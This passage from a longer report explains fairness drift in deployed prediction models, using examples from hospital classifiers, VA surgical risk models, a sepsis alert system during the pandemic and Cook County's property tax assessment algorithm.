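so an estimate can easily be 11 points too high or too low. The gap between two such groups has a standard error of 0.08, which is more than the whole allowance. By a standard approximation, the chart for true positives would raise a false alarm about once in 120 periods. With a quarter as many patients, it would do so about once in ten. To bring one group's standard error down to 0.02, the hospital would need 400 real cases, or 4,000 patients.

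All 500 patients count towards the flagging rate, so it is easier to measure, with a standard error of less than 0.02. A hospital can therefore measure this rate, which changes when a disease spreads, much more precisely than the rate that shows whether the classifier is missing a larger share of sick patients.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, recommend reporting the smallest gap a test could reliably detect alongside the gap it found. By their formula, a test on two groups with 50 actual cases each has an 80% chance of detecting a gap in true positive rate of about 22 percentage points. In their synthetic patient data, the gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any of 16 diseases. The smallest detectable gap for age was 33 points, so the tests could not rule out a serious disparity. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic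 Fairness* uses the term "no-power zone" for group sizes at which the data cannot support a finding of unfairness, and proposes different tests for small and large groups.

Very small groups can also produce large gaps by chance. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) examined records of US defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. One model had an equalized odds gap of 1.0, the largest possible, but the test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the gap to 0.296.

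*Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) describes a monitor that ignores groups below a chosen size. On census income data, setting the minimum at 500 people removed two groups, including the dataset's 311 American Indian and Eskimo people, and reduced the measured flagging gap from 0.330 to 0.288. The lower figure is less affected by chance, but the monitor no longer protects those 311 people. Pooling data from several periods would keep them in the monitoring but would slow detection.

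### Tests on simulated drift

Roy and colleagues also tested a cumulative sum monitor on synthetic patients, in batches of 1,200. It compared people who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, with people who had commercial insurance. For each batch, it tracked the equalized odds gap, which is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates between the two groups. From the twentieth batch on, the researchers progressively lowered the scores of sick people in the uninsured or Medicaid group, so the model missed more of them. The equalized odds gap could change because the scores given to sick people in that group had changed.

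They ran 48 simulations, covering 16 diseases in three randomly generated cohorts, with three alarm limits:

| Limit, in standard deviations | Drifts detected, of 48 | Average delay when detected, in batches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.5 | 59 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.5 | 27 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 | 11 |

At the middle setting, the degraded model scored about 3,000 patients during the average delay before the alarm. All 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and seven of the eight missed drifts came from another, whose gap was noisier before the drift began. The monitor set its limit according to that noise, so it was least sensitive in the cohort where drift was hardest to detect. A limit that works at one hospital may therefore fail at another, even for the same disease.

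Narla simulated a different problem, a fairness correction that wears off. He applied a standard correction to models for lending, criminal justice, education and other fields, then moved the flagging gap 60% of the way back to its original value. The monitor was set to ignore gaps up to 0.11. Of the 21 models, nine triggered an alarm within two steps of release because the correction had never brought their gaps below 0.1. Another five triggered one seven or eight steps into the simulated shift. The other seven never did, though the gap in one of them reached nearly 0.13, too briefly to trigger an alarm. Since Narla set the path of the gap in advance, the test shows how the monitor responds to a given drift, but not how often corrections wear off. Both studies created their drift artificially, whereas Davis and colleagues looked for it in real records by testing surgical risk models on later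 years of data from veterans' hospitals.

### Monitoring without labels

Calculating true and false positive rates requires labels, the patients' actual outcomes, which may arrive months later or never. Treatment can also distort the labels. If doctors treat flagged patients early enough to prevent the disease, correct warnings will look like false alarms.

Monitoring the flagging rate requires no labels. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) monitored the share of mammograms that a cancer detection model classed as negative, which is one minus the flagging rate. When they simulated a sudden change of 1.5 standard deviations, the CUSUM chart detected it within five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms.

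In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran a similar chart on the output of two commercial chest X-ray systems, using past images from a British hospital trust. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. They tested for a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result, after adjusting for age and sex, and found little drift. They did not chart demographic groups separately. In the worked example, the odds of a flag in group B slightly more than double, so a chart for that group alone could detect the change. In a chart that pooled equal numbers from both groups, the odds would rise by only about half.

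Under the theorem's assumption, a hospital can use the old true and false positive rates with the current flagging rate to solve the first formula for the base rate. With 31% of group B flagged, the answer is (0.31 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30, which is correct. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a hospital can also estimate the classifier's current error rate and fairness gaps this way.

However, this calculation assumes that the classifier's error rates have not changed, and the hospital cannot confirm that from the share of people flagged. Suppose the disease had not spread, and the false positive rate in group B had risen from 10% to 26% because a laboratory changed its equipment. The classifier would again flag 31% of the group, this time 80 sick and 230 healthy people per 1,000. The formula would again give a base rate of 30%, and the hospital would conclude that three quarters of the flags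 were right when the true share was about a quarter. Even a small random sample of diagnoses would help the hospital distinguish a rise in disease from a rise in false positives.

Some developers instead monitor a model's explanations, assuming that a model that relies on the same features still works as before. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested this with SHAP, which calculates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They trained a model on the COMPAS records and then added random noise to the defendants' age and race. Accuracy fell by only about four points in each group, but the false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the privileged group. The gap widened from 28 to 34 points, although the privileged group's rate rose more in relative terms. The SHAP explanations stayed largely stable, and age was not among the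 five most important features before or after the noise was added. An auditor who relied on the explanations would have missed the harm to both groups.

Zafar and colleagues propose combining several signals that need no labels. One of them estimates a model's performance from its own confidence, which works only if the model's scores are calibrated. Once the disease becomes more common in group B, that group's scores are too low, so the estimate would be wrong for the group that most needs checking. The combined system raised an alert in all 22 tests, but every test contained drift, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

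## Surgical risk models in US veterans' hospitals, 2013 to 2023

Davis and colleagues trained three surgical risk models on records of 2013 operations from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital system for veterans. They then checked every quarter until 2023 how well the models worked for Black and White patients and for women and men.

Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, had already used the term fairness drift and asked whether and when a hospital should pause a tool because of it. The 2025 study added that updating a model could itself cause fairness drift. *Fairness Drift* (2026) has since applied the term outside medicine, to property tax assessments.

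### The patients and the models

The American College of Surgeons offers a public calculator that estimates a patient's risk of 13 complications, to help surgeons and patients decide about an operation. Davis and colleagues built their own models with similar inputs, such as existing illnesses and the type of operation, rather than testing the calculator itself. The models predicted three outcomes within 30 days of surgery: death, unplanned readmission to hospital, and pneumonia. Each was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. None used race or ethnicity as an input.

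The records covered 1,739,666 operations on about 1.04 million people. The team used the 172,345 operations from 2013 for training, tuning and a first test, and the other 1,567,321 to see how the models' performance changed over time. Men accounted for 91% of the operations and White patients for 79%. Women's share rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023, while the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. About 1% of patients died within 30 days and about 2% developed pneumonia.

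The surgeons' calculator gives patients a percentage, but measuring accuracy requires a threshold for flagging patients. For each model, the team chose the threshold with the highest average of the true positive rate and the specificity, which is the share of non-cases that the model leaves unflagged. These thresholds were low, at a predicted risk of 3.8% for death, 8.8% for readmission and 3.7% for pneumonia, so most flagged patients never had the predicted outcome. In the 2013 test, only 3.7% of the patients flagged as at risk of death died.

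Accuracy in this study is almost the same as specificity because most patients have no complications. The model for predicting death correctly classified 77.5% of survivors and 77.6% of all patients. If it had missed every death, its accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

This explains why the models in the 2013 test were 9 to 12.5 points more accurate for women than for men but caught a smaller share of women's complications. The share was 13.8 points lower for readmission and 17.9 points lower for pneumonia. Women had complications less often, so the models probably tended to give them lower scores, and fewer women crossed the shared threshold, whether or not they fell ill. A difference in accuracy between the sexes therefore mostly reflects a difference in false alarms rather than in the share of complications caught.

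The test could not show whether the model for predicting death also missed more women. It included about 2,600 operations on women, and even at the average death rate, fewer than 30 of those patients would have died. The estimated gap in true positive rate was 8.6 points in women's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −22.5 to +21.5.

### How the updates worked

The team ran two versions of each model through the ten years. One stayed as it was in 2013, and the other went through an updating procedure whose parts Davis, in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, her dissertation, had developed:

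1. A calibration curve shows how often the outcome really occurs at each level of predicted risk. If 4% of patients with a predicted risk of 5% get pneumonia, the curve stands at 4% there. The procedure adjusts the curve as new patients' outcomes arrive, so that it follows recent experience.
2. A drift detector called Adwin, short for adaptive windowing, tracks the distance between the predictions and the curve. It raises an alarm only if that distance grows, and it picks out a window of recent cases that reflect the model's current performance.
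3. A statistical test uses those cases to compare four options. The hospital can keep the model, multiply everyone's odds by one factor (an intercept correction), also stretch or compress the spread of the predictions (linear recalibration), or fit a flexible curve. The test favours the mildest option that performs about as well as the more complex ones.

Ma, Jia and Zhang found in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* that a mild correction, adjusting only the intercept, was more reliable than refitting the whole model when recent outcomes were scarce and the error was mainly global. But an error that affects women and men differently is not global, and none of the four options can apply a different correction to each sex. Each converts old scores into new ones by a single rule, so a woman and a man with the same old score always get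 the same new score.

An example shows why such a rule favours the majority. Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk of pneumonia for each of 900 men and 100 women. The women's true risk is still 5%, but the men's has fallen to 3%. The average risk is now 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 5% = 3.2%, so the update gives everybody a score of 3.2%. The men's predictions improve from two points too high to 0.2 points too high, while the women's, which were correct, are now 1.8 points too low. The women's scores are also now below the 3.7% threshold, so the model no longer flags any of them.

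The growing number of women having surgery at the VA would hardly have changed this. The corrected score would be 3.15% if women made up 7.6% of the patients in the example, and 3.23% if they made up 11.5%. The alarm also gives more weight to the majority, because it depends on the average error across all patients. If predictions became two points worse for the 100 women alone, the average error would grow by only 0.2 points, which the detector might not register.

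### What the updates did overall

All three models needed their first correction in 2014, within about a year of their training data. The death model needed one more, in 2018. The pneumonia model needed four in total and the readmission model needed six, including two each in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted outcome rates.

Without updates, accuracy and calibration deteriorated in every model, most of all for readmission. Updating stabilised calibration for death and pneumonia but did not restore accuracy. For readmission it restored both, but the updated model caught a smaller share of real readmissions than the original had at the start. Without updates, that share had risen over the years while accuracy fell, which means the model was flagging more patients, both those who were later readmitted and those who were not. The updates presumably lowered the risk scores, which removed many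 false alarms but also some correct warnings.

The cause of the drift is harder to identify. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, a review from an expert group at the UK medicines regulator, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes in patients' characteristics, in how common the outcome is, and in the relation between the two. They warn that all three can look alike in performance figures. The VA records contain signs of at least two. Readmissions became rarer, and recorded heart failure rose from 9.9% of operations in 2013 to 12.3% in the later years, while the death rate barely moved. If more patients had a diagnosis that raised the death model's risk estimates, but the death rate did not rise, false alarms would increase. This is a plausible explanation for the falling accuracy, but the VA study did not test it.

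### Black and White patients

The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both races, but it fell further for Black patients. The difference between the declines was statistically significant at the 1% level. In the 2013 test, the model had been 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients, but the steeper decline erased that lead and left the model less accurate for them. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the new gap. A single correction rule can reduce false alarms for everyone, but it reduces them more for Black patients only if their scores happen to lie where the correction is largest.

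The readmission model got worse overall, but its racial gaps stayed stable because it deteriorated about equally for both groups. Calibration gaps between the races were also generally stable in all three models, with or without updates, except in 2023, when they rose for pneumonia and readmission. A hospital that monitored only racial gaps would have missed the largest decline in the study.

### Women and men

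The models' higher accuracy for women grew in all three original versions. Since women started ahead, this means that accuracy fell further for men. Updating had a different effect in each model:

| Model | Corrections, 2014–2023 | Women's lead in accuracy, 2013 test | Change in the lead without updates | Change in the lead with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | 12.5 points | Widened | Widened less |
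| Readmission | 6 | 9.6 points | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
| Pneumonia | 4 | 9.0 points | Widened | Widened about as much |

One possible reason a rule that ignores sex could close a gap between the sexes is that more healthy men than healthy women had scores just above the threshold. Lowering everybody's score would then remove more false alarms for men. The effect depends on where each group's scores lie, which would explain why the same procedure worked for readmission and failed for pneumonia.

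The calibration gap, however, narrowed in both the original pneumonia model and the original death model. Davis and colleagues measured calibration with the integrated calibration index, which is the average distance between the predicted risks and the calibration curve. In the 2013 test, the pneumonia model's predictions were off by 0.6 percentage points on average, and by 0.4 points more for women than for men, although a difference that small could be chance. Over the next ten years, the original model's calibration stayed about the same for women and got worse for men, so the model became fairer by this measure without giving women better predictions.

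Updating the pneumonia model then improved calibration for both sexes, but more for men, which widened the gap again after it had been narrowing. The researchers think this is probably because the records contained ten times as many operations on men. Anyone who judged the update only by its effect on the gap would wrongly conclude that it was harmful. Reporting each group's calibration next to the gap is an easy way to avoid this mistake.

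### Why the two measures disagreed

Over the same years, the original pneumonia model became fairer between the sexes in calibration but less fair in accuracy. A decline in the model's performance for men could explain both changes. The model was initially better calibrated for men than for women but less accurate, so a decline for men on both measures would narrow the calibration gap and widen the accuracy gap.

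Suppose the average calibration error is 0.5 points for men and 0.9 for women, and accuracy is 80% for men and 89% for women. The model then starts to overestimate men's risk. Their calibration error rises to 0.9 points, and as more healthy men cross the threshold, their accuracy drops to 76%. With no change for women, the calibration gap falls from 0.4 points to zero, while the accuracy gap grows from 9 points to 13.

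Calibration and error rates are both valid measures, and the choice between them depends on how people use the prediction. A patient deciding whether to have an operation needs a percentage she can trust, so calibration matters more for a tool like the surgeons' calculator. If a ward gives extra care to everyone above a threshold, error rates matter more, and they should include the true positive rate, because accuracy can be high even when a model misses many cases.

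The study was exploratory. The researchers tested many trends without adjusting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance level than usual. They compared only two races and two sexes, because other groups became too small once the data were divided by quarter. They measured only the models' performance, so the results do not show whether fairness drift would have changed anyone's treatment. The study provides good evidence that gaps can move in either direction over a decade, and that correcting a model for all patients together does not reliably fix those gaps. The evidence is much weaker on how often this happens, especially in hospitals where half the patients are women.

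### Updates in other medical models

Davis and colleagues only recalibrated their models. Hospitals can also retrain a model from scratch, which does allow it to learn different patterns for different groups. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, studied retraining with glucose readings from 496 Americans under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their model predicted which weeks would bring more than three episodes of very high blood sugar, each lasting at least three hours. They divided each of four datasets into six batches by date and compared four policies. The table shows the average gap in true positive rate between two groups, in percentage points:

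| Policy | Sex | Age | Caregiver's education | Family income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Retrain on the newest batch only | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Retrain on a random sample of past data | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Retrain on all past data | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

Retraining on only the newest batch gave larger average gaps than retraining on all past data for age, education and income, but it gave the smallest gap of all for sex. These averages only partly support the conclusion by Bilionis and colleagues that using only the newest batch consistently made disparities worse. The gaps are also hard to interpret because batches averaged only about 20 patients. The researchers ignored the direction of each gap, so chance differences could not cancel out and would have inflated every figure in the table. The model was also weak. It scored a high-risk week above a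 low-risk one only about 60% to 65% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%.

The study's more distinctive finding is that up to 7% of predictions for individual patients flipped between high and low risk from one retraining to the next. The researchers called a patient's predictions unstable if more than a fifth of them flipped. Predictions were unstable for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones, and for 5.4% of children from lower-income families and 3.6% of those from higher-income families. A family may therefore receive contradictory advice even when the model's average performance has not changed.

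The researchers also tried a safeguard that withholds predictions for patients who differ too much from those in the training data. It withheld predictions more often from children in poorer families. These children lost the benefit of a prediction, although their cases went to a clinician for review.

Adding new information to a model can disadvantage people for whom that information is missing. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) compares such an update with ordinary retraining in a system that issues alerts for the patients with the highest scores. In one experiment, alerts went to the top 20%, so each patient who moved into that group displaced another. Among admitted patients without laboratory results, the share flagged fell by 72% to 80% in each of five racial groups, and from 6.3% to 0.7% for those on Medicaid. Admitted patients with laboratory results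 did better in every racial group.

An audit by race could easily have missed this, because every racial group lost a similar proportion of its alerts. The people who lost alerts had missing data in common. Several changes to the model reduced the harm but did not remove it, whereas changing how the system drew up the alert list closed the gap.

An auditor can measure how an update changed a gap by running the old and new versions on the same patients, as Davis and colleagues did, but the result may look more certain than it is. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated such audits with 1,250 patients per reporting period. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true change in the gap in 95% of audits. In one setting, intervals calculated with one common method contained it in 92.2% of audits, and those calculated with another standard method in only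 84.55%. The second method therefore missed the true change in about 15% of audits, roughly three times the intended 5%.

### The sepsis model in the pandemic

Drift in the VA models took years to build up, but in spring 2020 the output of a widely used sepsis model changed within weeks. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the software company Epic made the model to alert staff to patients who may have it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, the 43% increase that Davis and colleagues cite. The number of patients fell by 35% over the same period, so the share who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

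Part of that increase could have occurred without any fault in the model, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and their remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have equalled 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The rest of the rise must have come from new patients who were sicker, false alarms, or both.

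The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported that there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to false alarms. The model had learned to associate fever with bacterial sepsis, and COVID-19 now gave many patients a fever for a different reason. This explanation is convincing, and one of the letter's signatories chaired the committee that switched the model off. However, Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. They add that even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward, and that hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. Neither publication compares the alerts by race or sex, so this clear case of drift is not evidence of fairness drift.

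A hospital can also cause such a jump by using a model on different patients. The 2022 paper by Davis and colleagues describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts and attempts. During its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one real case. In February 2021 the hospital began using the model on a much broader population, and the number rose to 136. For the kinds of patients it had covered before, the number was only 22. Judging by the overall figure, the model appeared to have stopped working, and only separate results for the original patients showed that it still worked for them.

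## Property tax assessments in Cook County while house prices moved

The assessor in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago and many of its suburbs, estimates what each home would sell for, and the owner's tax bill depends on that estimate. The official assessed value is 10% of the estimate (Cook County Assessor's Office, *How Residential Property Is Valued*), but the figures below use the full estimate. Each year the county reassesses one of three regions: Chicago, the northern suburbs, or the southern and western suburbs (here "the South"). A home's estimate therefore usually stays the same for three years while its market price changes.

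Unlike the surgical risk models, which scored new patients every day, these predictions stay fixed until the next reassessment. Each sale before then shows how far the prediction for that property was from its market price. In *Fairness Drift*, Meng Liu of Washington University in St. Louis used these sales to study an algorithm that was introduced in the three regions in three successive years.

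### How an assessment can be regressive

Suppose one home sells for $100,000 and another for $400,000, and the assessor valued them at $120,000 and $360,000. The assessment ratio (the estimate divided by the sale price) is 1.2 for the cheaper home and 0.9 for the more expensive one. If the tax is 2% of the estimate, the owners pay $2,400 and $7,200, or 2.4% and 1.8% of the sale prices. This pattern is called price regressivity. Berry (2021), in *Reassessing the Property Tax*, found it across the United States, with ratios about twice as high for the cheapest tenth of homes in a jurisdiction as for the most expensive tenth.

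Liu measures regressivity with a price slope, which is the change in the logarithm of the ratio when the logarithm of the price rises by one. A negative slope means that cheaper homes have higher ratios. For the two homes above, it is

ln(0.9 ÷ 1.2) ÷ ln(400,000 ÷ 100,000) ≈ −0.21

Chicago's slope in 2020 was about −0.43. At that slope, a home that costs twice as much as another has a ratio about 26% lower.

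Some of this slope would appear even if every assessment were accurate. Suppose the assessor correctly values two identical homes at $200,000 each. One owner is in a hurry and accepts $180,000, while the other finds an eager buyer who pays $220,000. Their ratios of assessed value to sale price are 1.11 and 0.91, so the home that sold for less looks over-assessed. Changes in the slope are therefore more informative than its level.

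### From township formulas to boosted trees

Until 2018 the county estimated home values with linear regression, a formula that adds fixed amounts for features such as floor area and age. Because each township had a single formula for all its homes, the estimates were too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. Staff then changed values by hand without keeping proper records of how often or by how much. After the Chicago Tribune and ProPublica exposed the resulting unfairness, Fritz Kaegi won the 2018 election for assessor.

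According to the Cook County Assessor's Office's model documentation, the new administration still used township models when it reassessed the North in 2019 and the South in 2020. In 2021 it switched to a single countywide model of gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Such a model can learn that an extra bathroom adds more to the price in one neighbourhood than in another. The new model also used more detailed location data, including flood risk, airport noise and distance to public transport. The office applied it to Chicago in 2021, the North in 2022 and the South in 2023.

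In 2021 only, the office added a correction after the model made its predictions. It divided similar homes in each township into fifths by predicted value, then moved the predictions in each fifth towards its recent sale prices if there were enough sales. This correction directly affects regressivity, so it is harder to tell whether the model itself made Chicago's assessments fairer.

### Separating the reform from the market

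The pandemic disrupted the housing market just as the reform began, so comparing Chicago before and after 2021 would mix the effects of the two. Liu used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the region that received the new model and subtracts the change over the same months in regions that had not yet received it. If the slope rose by 0.25 in Chicago and by 0.05 in the suburbs, the estimated effect would be 0.20.

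The subtraction is valid only if, without the reform, Chicago's slope would have moved in parallel with the suburban slopes. The slopes moved roughly in parallel before the reform, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it.

The main analysis covered 176,567 sales of single-family homes from 2018 to 2022. It compared homes only with others that sold in the same township and quarter, so a uniform rise in a township's assessments could not affect the result. It also controlled for lasting differences between townships' slopes and for changes that affected the whole county.

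### A large effect in Chicago and almost none in the North

The reform raised Chicago's slope by 0.216 on average over the next two years, which removed about half of the regressivity. The change appeared in the first quarter and did not fade. The average error fell from 40.0% of the sale price in 2018 to 28.0% in 2021. Errors fell by 32% in the cheapest third of census tracts and 39% in the most expensive third, but by only 21% in the middle third. One would expect this pattern if the old formulas had pulled estimates towards the middle.

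Liu illustrates the effect with a $200,000 home and a $543,000 home. The cheaper home's assessment fell by about 19% relative to the other's. If the whole change came from lowering the cheaper home's assessment, its owner would save about $660 a year. She would save less if part of the change came from raising the expensive home's assessment.

The reform also changed how assessments varied with race. In 2020, homes in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had lower ratios than equally priced homes elsewhere. The old system relied on coarse neighbourhood averages, so it tended to undervalue a $300,000 home in a cheaper, mostly Black area. The reform weakened this link between race and ratios by about a third. That reduced an advantage for some owners in those neighbourhoods, but many others there own cheap homes and gained because ratios fell less steeply with price after the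 reform. The estimate for race is less certain than the one for price. Similar changes also occurred at suburban reassessments, including one that did not use the new model.

Owners can appeal their assessments, and owners of expensive homes do so more often and more successfully. The Cook County Treasurer's Office examined more than two million appeals from 2021 to 2023 and concluded that the process made the tax more regressive. Yet Liu found the same effect of 0.216 using the values after both stages of appeal. These findings are compatible because appeals can make the tax more regressive by the same amount under the old and new models, which leaves the difference between the models unchanged.

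In the North, the old values were already much better, with a slope of about −0.22 and an average error of 17.1%. The 2022 reassessment reduced the error only to 15.9%. Its estimated effect on the slope was 0.042, with a standard error of 0.029, so the true effect could easily be zero.

### Fairer assessments in the South without any reassessment

The 2023 reassessment in the South had an estimated effect of only 0.007, with a standard error of 0.033, although the South seemed to need the reform as much as Chicago did, since its slope in 2017 was −0.46.

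Part of Liu's explanation begins years before the new model arrived. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The two homes from the earlier example show what this does to frozen assessments:

| | Cheaper home | Dearer home |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor's estimate, frozen | $120,000 | $360,000 |
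| Price at the start | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Ratio at the start | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Price after rises of 40% and 10% | $140,000 | $440,000 |
| Ratio afterwards | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The slope between these homes goes from −0.21 to −0.04, so the tax becomes nearly proportional to price although neither assessment has changed. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the South, where the slope had moved from −0.46 to −0.38 by 2020 with the 2017 values still in force. The 2020 reassessment then raised the slope by only another 0.02.

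This is fairness drift in a favourable direction. When assessments are fixed and prices rise at different speeds, the direction of the drift depends on which prices rise faster. The drift can also be harmful. Liu cites research on Detroit, where assessments became sharply regressive because home values fell faster than the assessor lowered the assessments.

Favourable drift does not lower anyone's bill. In the example, the owner of the cheaper home still pays $2,400, though this is now a smaller share of the home's value. The next reassessment can also end this relief abruptly. *Brace For Impact* (Quig and Nitkin, 2025) reported that assessments had doubled for 37,000 homes on Chicago's South and West Sides at the 2024 reassessment, partly because investors had pushed up prices. An increase like this may make an assessment match the market and still leave the owner with a bill she cannot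 afford.

### New values after the boom had stalled

The new model was trained on past sales and valued each southern neighbourhood at roughly the level its prices had reached. Repeat sales of the same homes show that prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods rose 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022. In 2023 they rose only 4%, while prices in the most expensive fifth rose 6%.

The 2023 values were therefore highest, relative to sale prices, in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest. If one neighbourhood's prices had risen ten percentage points a year faster than another's, its assessment ratio was about 3.4% higher. In Chicago in 2021, where prices in the fast-rising neighbourhoods kept rising, the same difference was associated with a ratio about 8% lower. Homes in many of the fast-rising neighbourhoods were cheap, so the model's errors made assessments more regressive in the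 South and less regressive in Chicago.

The next table compares the old and new assessed values with the same sales, from the year of each reassessment. Its figures differ slightly from the main estimates because it uses a simpler calculation. The slope across neighbourhoods compares neighbourhood averages, and the slope within neighbourhoods compares homes close to each other.

| | Chicago 2021 | North 2022 | South 2023 |
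|---|---|---|---|
| Overall slope, old → new values | −0.39 → −0.20 | −0.23 → −0.21 | −0.39 → −0.43 |
| Slope across neighbourhoods | −0.12 → +0.10 | +0.04 → −0.01 | +0.05 → −0.08 |
| Slope within neighbourhoods | −0.70 → −0.55 | −0.40 → −0.34 | −0.74 → −0.73 |
| Average error | 35.3% → 27.9% | 30.5% → 15.9% | 36.4% → 26.6% |

The figures across neighbourhoods support Liu's account. Changes in house prices had already removed the South's regressivity at this level, and the new values brought a little of it back. If the slope had still been −0.23, as in 2017, the same new values would have improved it by 0.15.

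Measured by the overall slope, the South was as regressive just before its reform as Chicago had been before its own, at −0.39. This is harder to reconcile with the claim that the market had left less to correct in the South. The outcomes differed because the new values reduced regressivity in Chicago but not in the South, where they hardly changed the slope within neighbourhoods.

Accuracy does not explain the difference in any simple way either. The South's 2020 values had become outdated by 2023, and replacing them cut the average error by about ten points, more than in Chicago. Liu argues that the reassessment added no accuracy because the resulting error, 26.7%, was the same as when the 2020 values were new, but this does not account for the error that had built up since. Much of the ten-point gain probably came from catching up with a general rise in prices, which makes estimates more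 accurate without changing the assessments of cheap homes relative to expensive ones.

In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) examined 26 million US property sales and found that more accurate assessments are usually less regressive. When they simulated giving models more information about each property, gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Better information about individual homes can reduce regressivity in a way that a uniform update to price levels cannot.

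### Why one deployment is not enough to judge the model

Someone who studied only Chicago in 2021 would conclude that the algorithm greatly improves fairness, and someone who studied only the South in 2023 that it does nothing. Both would be attributing some of the market's effect to the algorithm.

In the North, the new model had no clear effect in 2022, but the 2025 reassessment, which used it again, improved the slope by about 0.10. Assessed values had been frozen between the two reassessments, and the slope had worsened from −0.21 to about −0.30 before the 2025 reassessment brought it back to −0.19. An evaluator who looked only at 2025 would report a clear gain in fairness, although northern assessments were about as regressive as three years earlier.

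Before-and-after studies have the same weakness. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms* (2025) summarises an evaluation by Christopher Berry, who calculated that owners of the cheaper 70% of homes had paid $1.9 billion less than they would have under the previous system. The Real Deal's *Kaegi credited with fixes to unfair tax system, but accuracy lags* (2025) reports that he also found continuing under-assessment. Liu points out that Berry did not estimate what would have happened without the reforms. The Chicago result suggests that much of the improvement was real, but the measured improvement would also include favourable drift in the South.

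An evaluator can also blame the algorithm too much. In *Achieving Fairness and Accuracy in Regressive Property Taxation*, Candogan, Han and Lu (2023) studied the county's 2022 model and attributed regressive taxation to the machine-learning algorithms. They are partly right, because changing how a model learns can reduce regressivity. *Fair Property Tax* (2026) describes a training method that penalises regressivity as well as error. On 2025 sales, it reduced the fall in the assessment ratio for each doubling of price from about 10% to 6%, with no loss of accuracy in dollar terms. But a test on a fixed set of sales cannot show how fair the assessments will be two years later, after prices have moved.

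### How strong the evidence is

The strength of the statistical evidence for the Chicago result depends on whether the analysis treats townships or regions as the independent units. The sales come from 38 townships, but the reform reached whole regions at once, so there are effectively only three units to compare. Treating townships as independent gives a p-value (the probability of so large an estimate if the reform had no effect) below 0.01. Liu prefers a method based on the three regions, which gives a p-value of 0.03 when the analysis accounts for neighbourhoods' racial make-up and 0.08 when it does not.

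An even simpler check is to estimate the effect as if each region in turn had been the one reformed in 2021. Chicago has the largest estimate, but with three regions that would happen by chance one time in three. The difference between Chicago and the South, which is central to Liu's argument, has a p-value below 0.01 by township and about 0.11 by region. The best reason to believe the Chicago result is its timing, because gradual changes in house prices would not produce a sudden jump in the quarter when the new values took effect.

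Liu's estimate also combines the effects of several changes. The same administration's earlier reassessments, which used township models, barely changed the slope in the North and changed it by 0.05 in the South, so new management alone is unlikely to explain Chicago's improvement. The correction that the office used only in 2021 may have contributed. Chicago's slope went from −0.44 in 2018 to −0.20 in 2021. In 2024, when the office used the new model without the correction, the slope was −0.29, so about two thirds of the improvement remained.

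The evidence is weakest on why the new model did so little within southern neighbourhoods. The county publishes its code but not the model's intermediate predictions, so Liu used archived data to build two substitutes, a boosted-tree model and a simpler additive formula. Their errors were similar from 2019 to 2022, while the price trend continued. In 2023, after the trend broke, the boosted-tree model had an error of 26.6% and the formula 25.9%. A flexible model may follow a recent trend more closely and so lose more accuracy when the trend ends. But the difference is small and comes from 1,751 sales. It also disappears when the models predict prices on the day of each sale instead of values on 1 January, the county's valuation date.

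### Auditing when the market moves

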